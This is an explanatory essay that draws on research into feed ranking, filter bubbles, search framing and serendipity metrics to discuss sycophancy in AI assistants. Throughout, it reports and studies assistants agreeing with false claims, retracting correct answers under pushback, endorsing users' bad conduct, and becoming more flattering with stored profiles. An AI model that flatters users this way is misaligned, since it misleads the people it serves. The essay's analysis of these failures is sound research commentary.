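# What research on serendipity and filter bubbles teaches about building AI assistants that do not flatter

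## How recommenders and assistants learn what pleases their users

A recommender system, such as the feed on Instagram, LinkedIn or X (formerly Twitter), is software that selects and orders items like articles, videos or posts for a particular user. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program built on a large language model that writes its own answers to a user's questions. Developers improve both in a similar way, by collecting signs that users are pleased and adjusting the system to get more of them. For a feed, the signs are mostly engagement, which is any user activity the platform can count, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and time spent. For an assistant, they are largely people's judgements about which of two answers is better. People often enjoy hearing that they are right, so both kinds of system can drift towards telling them so.

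Researchers have spent more than fifteen years trying to widen the range of what recommenders show, while most research on flattering assistants dates from 2023 or later. How much the older research helps with flattery depends on how each kind of system works.

### How a feed decides what comes first

X is the best-documented case because the company has released large parts of its code since 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what happens when a user opens the For You timeline. The system first gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts seem to fit the user's interests. To rank them, a machine-learning model predicts how the user will engage with each one. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements. Other platforms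 work similarly. On Instagram, the late ranking stage scores a few hundred candidates per request (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Baseline and Incremental*). LinkedIn's model predicts, among other things, whether a member will linger on, like, comment on or share a post (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*).

The ranking step is the one to understand. For each post the model produces a list of probabilities: the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

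score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k, and wₖ is the weight the platform gives it. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can turn out right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each action is worth. In 2023, X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5.

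Take a user who believes that running ruins the knees, and two posts competing for the top slot. One agrees ("told you so, all my running friends need new knees"). The other, by a physiotherapist, argues that running does healthy knees no harm. With invented predictions:

| Action | Weight (2023) | Chance, agreeing post | Chance, contrary post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
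| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The agreeing post scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.285. The contrary post scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.435 and goes on top, although the user is five times as likely to like the other one. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply down to 5.0. Put that into the table, leave the other two weights alone, and the agreeing post wins by 0.20 to 0.18. Neither the user nor the posts have changed. (The toy numbers sit close to a tie, which exaggerates the effect. When Li and Gao rebuilt the algorithm and ran it on posts from the 2024 US election, the new weights left the order almost as it was, with a rank correlation of 0.995.)

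Engagement can therefore reflect anger as well as approval. A reply adds to the score whether it thanks the author or insults them, so a post that infuriates people can rise in the ranking. Li and Gao call this property "engagement fungibility": any predicted reaction can stand in for any other at a fixed rate. Some signals limit this effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet". But a feed still mainly learns what a user reacts to, and only indirectly what the user agrees with.

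It also learns a good deal about the user that has nothing to do with the post, such as how readily they like posts in general. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between Instagram's prediction of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking. Instagram's engineers tune the weights automatically in live tests against a few headline measures. The paper names sessions and daily active users as Meta's core measures of visiting and retention, but these don't show whether anyone came away better informed.

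Outsiders know more about how these formulas are structured than about how they behave in use. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where X's running code depends on a model, service, label list or setting missing from the code release, and the components that rank and filter posts are among the hardest to inspect.

### The filter bubble and its neighbours

In 2011 the internet activist Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*, which gave this worry its name. Pariser had noticed that conservative friends were vanishing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on what his liberal friends posted. He also described two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill. One got news of the spill and the other got investment information. Pariser hypothesised that each click gives the system more information about what a person likes, so the next selection matches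 those likes more closely. In time, he thought, the person sees one-sided information without having chosen it and without being able to see what is missing.

A loop of this sort does exist. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes it formally as two coupled systems, in which recommendations change the user's internal state and the user's behaviour changes the recommender's estimate of that user. The paper criticises standard designs for treating preferences as fixed, which ignores the effect of recommendations on users. But a loop need not end in a bubble. The paper's introductory example is about boredom, with an attention span that shrinks at every step unless good videos replenish it. Whether real feeds narrow what people see is an empirical question that Pariser's anecdotes could not settle.

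A filter bubble is a one-sided supply of information produced by a personalising algorithm. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whatever the cause. If the user worried about knees follows only disappointed ex-runners and reads their posts in chronological order, the user is in an echo chamber that no algorithm created. It would be a filter bubble if the same user followed plenty of physiotherapists but the ranking put their posts far down the feed. Changing the ranking can do little for someone who has never followed anyone with a dissenting view.

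Diversity is how much the items shown to one user differ from each other in topic, source or viewpoint. A feed that covers football, recipes and bad knees is diverse in topic but may still give only one view about knees. Serendipity is finding by chance something unexpected that turns out to be welcome and worthwhile, such as a history of the marathon that the user would never have searched for. Researchers measure it in several ways that do not always agree. A challenge is an item or reply that contradicts what the user believes or has done, as the physiotherapist's post does, and it may or may not be welcome. These three are fairly easy to confuse, but a result about one is weak evidence about another. For example, readers who enjoy a more varied feed may not enjoy being contradicted.

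### How an assistant learns from comparisons

An assistant starts as a language model trained to continue text. To make it useful, the developer shows human raters a request with two possible answers and asks which is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives a higher score to the answer that raters would pick. Further training then pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it from straying too far from the model it started as. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike a feed's predictions, which are specific to each user, the reward model combines the tastes of many raters and is applied to everyone.

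An assistant can learn to agree with users from the choices raters make between answers. For example, a rater might read a message claiming that running ruins the knees, then choose between an answer that pleasantly agrees and one that corrects the claim. If raters pick the pleasant answer somewhat more often than its accuracy warrants, the reward model will learn to give higher scores for agreement itself. There is evidence that they do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who examined existing comparison data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Comparing raters with one another will not reveal a bias they all share.

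Training can then amplify this leaning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, roughly, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highest. Training has little effect where the original model would almost always have corrected the user, but where its answers are more mixed, even a small tilt in the scores can have a real effect. Such tilts were common in their experiments, and behaviour drifted in every configuration tested. The best-known case outside the laboratory is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew as too flattering and blamed on over-reliance on short-term user feedback.

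### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the evidence warrants. The most obvious form is agreeing with a false claim. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that agrees when a user says Sydney is the capital of Australia. An assistant can also give a correct answer, then retract it when the user asks "Are you sure?" without offering new evidence.

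Endorsing a user's conduct is harder to identify, because there is often no fact to check. For example, a user describes cutting off a friend and asks whether that was fair, and the assistant says it was. Cheng (2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of the respondents under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice, and people who ask for such advice often want an outside opinion. An assistant may also give undeserved praise, such as calling a mediocre essay brilliant. All of these have subtler forms. If a user asks, "since running ruins the knees, what should I take up instead?", an assistant that simply recommends swimming leaves the premise unchallenged, even though it never explicitly agrees with it.

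Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by whether the assistant defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone and omission. Forty-four papers studied open agreement with wrong answers to checkable questions, while only one studied deference to the user's abilities through tone and omission. The same team surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts agreed much less on which behaviours qualify. Most recognised flattery as sycophancy, but not softened feedback or the avoidance of criticism.

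How a benchmark defines sycophancy can change how a model ranks. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice. A mitigation that works on one benchmark may have no effect on the other.

Some researchers define sycophancy more narrowly. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) requires a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a resulting loss of accuracy, scrutiny or proper correction. By this definition, neither warmth alone nor changing an answer in light of better evidence is sycophantic. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word itself,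 because a sycophant flatters for personal advantage and a language model has no interests to advance. That seems right as a matter of definition, but the behaviour still needs a name. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) makes a more practical complaint. It identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature it reviews, but found no study that measured how people perceive the behaviour.

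The definition limits sycophancy to agreement "beyond what the evidence warrants," so agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, and contradicting that user does not reduce sycophancy. An assistant can also avoid flattery without challenging the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an assistant that affirms the user's views with a neutral one that lays out several perspectives, and some of its experiments add an assistant that argues back. If users are content with the neutral assistant, that does not show they would tolerate the one that argues.

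### Where feeds and assistants part ways

A recommender picks from what other people have written. If none of the 1,700 candidate posts contains an argument for running, no choice of weights can show the user one. An assistant writes its own replies, so it can produce a counter-argument on demand and fit it to the user's reasons. This also makes a slant harder to detect, because auditors can count the posts a feed leaves out, but an assistant's slant may be in an adjective or a missing caveat. When an assistant makes the same point as the physiotherapist's post, the disagreement comes from the product itself rather than from the physiotherapist.

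A feed also has room for posts the user may disagree with. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-aided reading of X's 2026 code and not the strongest source, counts 35 posts per request. It describes a step after scoring that marks down posts too similar to others already chosen, with a single setting to trade score against variety. A user can easily scroll past one contrary post among 35. An assistant usually gives one answer, in which it has to agree, disagree or set out both sides. It can put the objection in the third paragraph, but the user is probably reading for the verdict.

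An assistant's disagreement is also addressed to the user directly. The physiotherapist wrote for anyone, and the platform has at most guessed from clicks what this user thinks about knees, but an assistant's correction answers a claim that the user has just typed. Du and colleagues observe that assistants' sycophancy mostly appears after the user has stated a view or feeling, and that it happens in private, with no bystanders to object. They borrow the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in company, and describe sycophantic replies as protecting it too much. An assistant that tells a user "no, that is not correct" can threaten the user's face in a way that a stranger's post seldom does.

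It is unclear which findings about feeds also apply to an assistant that replies to one person about something they have just said. A direct correction may upset users more than an opposing post would and drive them away sooner. It may also persuade them better, because it addresses their actual reasons. Even if readers tolerate one opposing article in ten, that wouldn't show that users would tolerate being contradicted in one answer out of ten.

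## Where one-sided information comes from: the algorithm, the user's choices and the user's question

The user who believes that running ruins the knees can end up seeing only one side of the argument in three ways. The recommender may rank the physiotherapist's post so low that the user never reaches it. The user may see the post and scroll past. Or the user may ask a search engine or an assistant "why is running bad for your knees", and so request one side before any system has selected anything. Each route needs a different remedy. Pariser put most of the blame on the algorithm. Later evidence suggests that the user's own choices and questions play a larger part, though how much larger depends on the platform.

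### Telling the algorithm from the user

A viewing history reflects both the algorithm's recommendations and the user's choices, so their effects are hard to separate. It records what a person clicked on, but not what the site offered or what the person would have watched without those recommendations. Some researchers therefore use bots, automated accounts that click through recommendations by a fixed rule. Bots show what the site offers, but not whether a real person would have picked something milder or more extreme. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined viewing histories with bots.

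The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 users from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected from October 2021 to December 2022. They deliberately included far more viewers of far-right channels than a random sample would contain. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot's preferences. One bot then played the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three each followed a different rule: always play the top "up next" video, pick at random from the 30 videos in the sidebar, or pick at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

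The rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the real person, the opposite of what we would expect if the recommender were pulling people towards the extremes. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so ten widened it by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Following recommendations for longer did not make the videos more extreme.

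People who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more of them afterwards. Using the same method to test whether the recommender causes this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that such a run mostly signals a change in the person's tastes. Bots that had watched the same run and then followed the recommendations moved on to less partisan material than the real people did. When the researchers switched some bots from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's, far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, while the homepage adjusted more slowly and still offered a few after 90.

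These results concern YouTube on desktop computers after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. The bots also compressed months of viewing into a few days. The bot representing the user's preferences replays a real person's viewing history, which YouTube's recommendations may have shaped. The experiment therefore compares a person's choices with the recommender's selections, rather than YouTube with and without a recommender. If someone discovered a far-right channel through a recommendation in 2018 and has watched it ever since, the experiment attributes that viewing to their own preferences.

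Audits that make a different comparison are less reassuring. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 bots and found that YouTube recommends ideologically congenial videos to partisan accounts. As the bots went deeper into the recommendations, ideological extremity did not rise meaningfully, but a growing share of the videos came from conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels. This is compatible with the other result, since recommendations can favor the user's side but do so less than the user's own choices.

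On TikTok, the For You feed leaves the user less to choose. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, set up 323 bot runs over 27 weeks. Most of the bots first watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, and a neutral group watched none. Both partisan groups then received more material from their own side than the neutral group did. The effect was lopsided: Republican accounts got about 11.5% more same-side content than Democratic ones, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Engagement figures could not account for the skew, and the cause remains unknown. These bots had no real person's choices to compare with, so the study shows that TikTok's feed follows an early signal of partisanship, but not whether people left to themselves would have gone further.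 *PersonaAct* (2026), which used simulated users on three short-video platforms, also found that content became less diverse, and that the chance of getting out again varied by platform. (Whether a slanted feed then changes anyone's politics is a separate matter. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* gives its answer for YouTube in its title.)

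When a language model ranks recommendations, its instructions strongly affect how one-sided they are. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, gave three models a person's recent YouTube history and the 30 videos in the sidebar, and asked them to reorder the list to suit that person. The study focused on right-leaning viewers. In YouTube's own order, a video that shared the viewer's leaning ranked above one that did not 50% of the time. In the models' order it did so 59% to 71% of the time, although the instruction did not mention politics. When the researchers also asked the models to broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial material, the figure dropped by 13 to 24 percentage points. The new lists lost most of the relevance gained by the first reordering, but were still at least as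 relevant as YouTube's. They were no more politically varied than YouTube's, so the added instruction mainly reversed the narrowing caused by asking the models to suit the viewer.

### What people read and what they like

If users' choices matter this much, it also matters which choices a system records. For *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built a copy of a social media site and filled it with posts by British or American politicians, half from the left and half from the right. Each person saw the posts in a random order, and the site showed only about the first 100 characters of each. For two minutes, people could click "Read more", which the researchers took as a sign of attention, or like and share posts. They ran the study once in the United Kingdom and three times in the United States, with roughly 3,300 people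 who clicked on something.

People's politics barely predicted which posts they opened. Someone one standard deviation to the right of average, or further right than about five people in six, had only about 8% higher odds than an average person of opening a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one. For likes and shares, that person's odds were nearly double the average person's, and more than triple in the American sample chosen to match the population.

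A system that learned only from likes and shares would therefore predict that its users want a much more one-sided feed than their reading suggests. If the user worried about their knee reads the physiotherapist's post to the end but doesn't click "like", a formula based on likes and retweets counts nothing in the post's favour. Some platforms avoid this problem; LinkedIn, for example, also predicts whether a member will linger on a post. Assistants may have a worse version of the problem. A thumbs-up, or a rater's choice between two answers, expresses approval, so it is probably closer to a like than to a click on "Read more". A correction that a user disliked but later acted on would leave no trace in such data, or a negative one.

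People can open a post without welcoming it, and some open posts in order to be annoyed. Barrie and colleagues also point out that a post's slant may be more obvious on a real platform, with its familiar names and pictures, than in 100 characters of text. If so, people might avoid the other side's posts more than they did here, and the gap between reading and liking would shrink. The study also gave everyone the same balanced feed, unlike the feeds of people who have spent years choosing whom to follow.

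### Searching for what one already believes

A search engine's strongest signal is the wording of the user's query. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people on what happens when that wording already leans one way. The paper describes how a belief shapes the search term, the engine returns the pages most relevant to that term, and those pages leave the belief roughly unchanged, even if the engine has no data about the user. After the 2020 US presidential election, for instance, the higher a state's Republican vote, the more its residents searched for "Trump won" rather than "Biden won" (a correlation of 0.53).

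To test the first link, Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics and then for the term they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated each term's slant. Most terms were neutral, but on every topic their slant correlated weakly and reliably with people's beliefs. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when another 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had been looking for confirmation, and the result held without them. People seem to search this way without looking for confirmation. For example, someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them types "coffee health risks" to find out about the risks.

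Leung and Urminsky then tested whether the slant affects people's beliefs. They assigned the search terms at random, because people who choose different terms differ in other ways too. On nuclear energy, for example, half the participants googled "nuclear energy is good" and half googled "nuclear energy is bad", and then everyone gave an opinion. In a later study, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of these queries instead. The table shows the difference in belief between the two groups in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

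| Topic | Slanted terms, when people chose their own | Correlation of belief and term | Difference after Google | Difference after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | significant, size unclear |
| Future petrol prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
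| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

(For caffeine and ChatGPT the paper prints 0.1, which is too small to fit its own significance test and is probably a misprint.)

People's beliefs differed because of the results they saw, not the words of the query. Leung and Urminsky told 251 people that they were looking at results for "benefits", for "risks" or for both, but showed everyone the same balanced page. The groups' beliefs did not differ. The results could also affect behaviour. In one study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for caffeine's benefits or its risks and then chose an energy drink to take home. In the "benefits" group, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of the "risks" group.

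The ChatGPT result is the most relevant one for assistants because the answers were not crudely one-sided. When asked about caffeine's health benefits, ChatGPT also warned that too much can cause insomnia, restlessness and a fast heartbeat. Such a warning is an easy way to make an answer look balanced, but readers' views still moved towards the slant of the query. The study did not vary the warning, so it cannot show why. One possible reason is that the warning mentions harms without making the case against caffeine, and covers only excess, which someone who drinks two cups a day can ignore. The rest of the answer is about benefits because the query asked for them.

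This happens less when people choose their own search terms than in the experiments behind the large numbers in the table, because those experiments assigned everyone a slanted term and most people don't choose one. In one study, 751 people gave their view of caffeine, wrote a search term, searched and gave their view again. Among those who used their own term, the earlier view strongly predicted the later one, with a coefficient of 0.64. The slant of the term accounted for 0.045 of that, or about 7%. Making everyone search for "caffeine health benefits and risks" lowered the coefficient to 0.55. So the wording of a search helps people keep their beliefs, but most of that persistence has other causes.

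### Broader results and a broader chatbot

People did not correct for narrow searches on their own. In a small study of 130 people, those prompted to search a second time held their earlier views as firmly as those who searched once. A prompt to reflect worked better in a study by Leung and Urminsky, who assigned 431 people to search for caffeine's benefits or its risks and asked half of them beforehand to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. This cut the gap between the two groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. That is a sizeable reduction for one question, but about half of the effect remained, and a real user would have to reflect before every search.

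The alternative is to change the results without asking the user to search differently. In several studies, people typed a term into what they thought was a new search engine. Some received the usual Google results for their term, while others received results for a broader query or a list that alternated between the two. The broader results changed people's beliefs about caffeine and about whether thinking declines with age. People did not rate the broader results as less useful or less relevant in any of these studies.

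The last study replaced the search engine with a chatbot. In it, 793 people each wrote a question about age and mental ability. Half got an answer from a version of ChatGPT instructed to be as relevant and accurate as possible, and the other half from a version instructed to give a balanced view, with pros and cons and several perspectives. Both versions answered the person's own question in about 250 words. Those who read the balanced answer then had a more favourable view of how mental abilities change with age (3.98 against 3.40), and the two groups rated their answers about equally useful and relevant.

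This is encouraging for anyone building an assistant, because a single instruction changed people's beliefs with no measured downside. But each person saw only one answer to one question, so the study can't show whether people would keep using such a chatbot. It also measured what people believed, not whether they were right, and a more positive view of the ageing mind is an improvement only if it is closer to the truth. And the broad chatbot only presented several views, without telling anyone that they were mistaken.

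The choice of topics also limits the findings. Few people hold strong views on caffeine or petrol prices, and Leung and Urminsky chose caffeine for many of the studies partly because beliefs about it are easy to change. They expect smaller effects where people hold firm views and discount evidence they dislike. Critics were calling President Biden too old for office at the time of the age question, but the researchers left him out of it to avoid partisan reactions. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a convinced opponent of vaccines would respond to a balanced answer. Broader answers can also do harm if the extra material is false, and they are a nuisance to someone who only wants the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower.

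Other experiments suggest that what a search turns up can matter more than why someone searched, so broadening a search helps only if the wider set of pages is better than the narrow one. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, which dealt with misinformation about South Korea and about ethnic Koreans in Japan, searching reduced false beliefs on average whatever goal the researchers set. False beliefs fell most among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for support for it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports nearly the opposite. In its first study, people who searched online to check a false or misleading story were about 6 percentage points more likely to rate it true, compared with a rise of about 7 points for true stories.

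### An assistant can narrow an answer without knowing the user

A recommender's first suggestions to a new user are generic, but an assistant can give a complete stranger a one-sided answer because the question may already contain the belief. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) compares a neutral question, "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", with a loaded one, "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" The seeds are harmless, but a model that answers the loaded question as asked has to name some harm. *FramingQA* (2026) asked models about the same facts in many such wordings and got inconsistent answers. Its questions contain no pushback and no "I think", so the inconsistency need not come from a tendency to please the user. The models may be reasoning from a false premise.

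Giving the assistant documents to read doesn't solve this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered health questions using retrieved documents. They were right most often when the question's wording favoured the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it favoured the wrong answer. This order held for every model and dataset. Helpful documents often failed to offset the effect of a misleading question.

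Newer assistants run their own searches, and some of them are badly affected too. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a balanced set of documents, some supporting the correct answer and some a wrong one, and planted a hypothesis before the search began. A wrong hypothesis cut accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, mostly because models switched to the wrong answer rather than hedging. The effect varied widely between models and was undetectable in Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a developer can evidently avoid the problem, at least in this test. The experiment does not show whether the affected models trusted the user, flattered the user or searched one-sidedly.

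The result may be the same for the user, but the distinction matters for training. An assistant that lists the benefits of caffeine for someone who asked about benefits hasn't praised anyone or endorsed a false claim, and a rater would probably call its answer good. Training that removes flattery could therefore leave this narrowing in place. One remedy is to broaden the question before answering it. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. Bing did not do this consistently, and they still found the narrow search effect when they tested it on caffeine.

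The system also affects which information the user gets. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the same query returned different sources and framing depending on the system. A neutral question can therefore still get a slanted answer.

### What memory adds

Many assistants now keep a record of past conversations or a short profile of the user, which gives them something like a recommender's knowledge of personal taste. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how this affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In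 all ten cases, forum users had decided that the person had. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. Another model classified the answers, and it matched the majority of three human judges about 82% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with the conversation history | Change with a stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
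| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

In three of the five models, a profile of a few lines raised agreement more than the full two weeks of conversation. The researchers supplied the profile together with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suspect that the instruction had more influence than the facts. In the two models where they could check, how well the model had understood the student's personality made no significant difference to agreement. Padding the conversation with unrelated chats that contained nothing about the student raised agreement by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, so part of the effect of a long history may come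 from its length alone.

Jain and colleagues also tested for political slant by asking two of the models to explain a policy on topics such as immigration or taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. A conversation history made no significant difference on average, but when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, the match rose significantly, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is closer to the classic filter bubble than the agreement about personal conflicts, which did not depend on the model knowing what the student believed.

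The sample was small, every history came from conversations with GPT-4.1 Mini, and the researchers built their own profiles because they could not test the companies' memory features directly. All five models are now old. Neither history nor profile affected GPT-5.1, the newest, but one model is too few to show a trend. The results without any history are perhaps more informative. Switching off the profile would have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure from roughly 75% to 30%, and in that remaining 30% the model had no information about the user except the user's own account of the quarrel.

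## What serendipity is and whether it satisfies users

Much of the one-sidedness in what users see comes from their own choices and questions, so a system that follows those choices will preserve it. To broaden what users see, a recommender has to offer things they did not ask for, and some of these have to be welcome or users will stop looking. Researchers have studied such welcome surprises, which they call serendipity, since the early 2000s. They first measured it with formulas applied to stored data and only later asked users in any detail about the experience, and the users' answers often don't match the formulas' results.

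### Serendipity as a formula

One of the most widely used measures comes from a 2010 paper by Mouzhi Ge, Carla Delgado-Battenfeld and Dietmar Jannach. It needs a baseline list, meaning the items that a very simple recommender would suggest, such as the most popular ones. Anything on that list counts as obvious. In its common form, the measure is the share of recommended items that are relevant to the user and missing from the baseline:

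serendipity = (recommended items that are relevant and not on the baseline list) ÷ (all recommended items)

Suppose a news site recommends ten articles to the user who worries about running and knees. Six are also on the site's most-read list. The user clicked on two of the other four, and the researcher counts those two as relevant because of the clicks. The list's serendipity score is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2.

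The weakness of this score is that it depends on which baseline the researcher chooses. If the researcher replaces the most-read list with articles from the sections this user usually reads, the new baseline might contain one of the two clicked articles. The score would then fall to 0.1, although the recommendations and the clicks are the same. The formula also doesn't measure whether the user felt surprised. A weekly column by the user's favourite writer may be too obscure for the most-read list, and would then count as serendipitous every week.

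Other measures compare an item with the user's past. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) compared articles recommended by *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch financial newspaper, with what each reader had read in the previous seven days. By this measure, the recommended articles were less surprising than those on the editors' front page in their authors and subject tags but more surprising in their content, so which set was more serendipitous depends on the attribute compared.

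Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics*, compared such measures with users' own reports. They showed 11,429 users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, one recommended product each and asked whether it was unexpected, novel and "a pleasant surprise". They then calculated 22 measures of surprise for the same products. (All were for single items, so the list formula above was not included.) The measures correlated only weakly with unexpectedness, at most 0.13. For pleasant surprise, the highest correlation was 0.037 and the other 21 were slightly negative. Products unlike those in a user's shopping history were no more likely to pleasantly surprise the user, and perhaps slightly less likely.

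Multiplying the five best measures by relevance raised their correlation with pleasant surprise to between 0.50 and 0.62. Adding timeliness, or whether the product came at the right moment, raised it to around 0.7. But users rated relevance and timeliness themselves, in the same questionnaire. People who like a product tend to rate it highly on everything, and a shop does not have those ratings when it decides what to recommend. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that a recommender could find pleasantly surprising products in advance. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Kang, Zhao and Chen, 2025) still describes a gap between stand-in measures and what users perceive, and explores whether language models could judge serendipity.

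### Making a list less repetitive

Developers who want variety often aim for diversity, which is easier to calculate than serendipity. The standard method is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998 for search results and summaries. It builds a list one item at a time, and at each step it picks the item with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the items already picked

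Similarity here means similarity to whichever picked item is closest. The developer sets λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At 1 the method ranks by relevance alone, and lower values penalise repetition more heavily. Here are four articles for the same user, with λ at 0.5 and invented numbers:

| Article | Relevance | Similarity to first pick | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why running wears out your knees | 0.9 | – | already picked |
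| Five signs your knees have had enough | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05 |
| A physiotherapist on why running is safe for healthy knees | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 |
| A short history of the marathon | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 |

The first article comes first because it is the most relevant and no other article has been picked yet for it to repeat. The marathon history comes second, although it is the least relevant of the four. If the two remaining articles resemble the marathon history less than they resemble the first article, their scores do not change, so the physiotherapist article comes last. Ranking by relevance alone would have put it third.

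Diversifying the list has pushed down the only article that contradicts the user, because that article shares its topic and most of its vocabulary with the first one. Suppose the developer instead measures similarity by the position an article takes on running and knees. The physiotherapist's article might then have a similarity of 0.1 to the first pick, and the marathon history, which takes no position, 0.5. The physiotherapist's article would score 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 and come second, while the marathon history would score 0. With the same method and λ, the user gets either a change of subject or a contrary view, depending on how the developer measures similarity.

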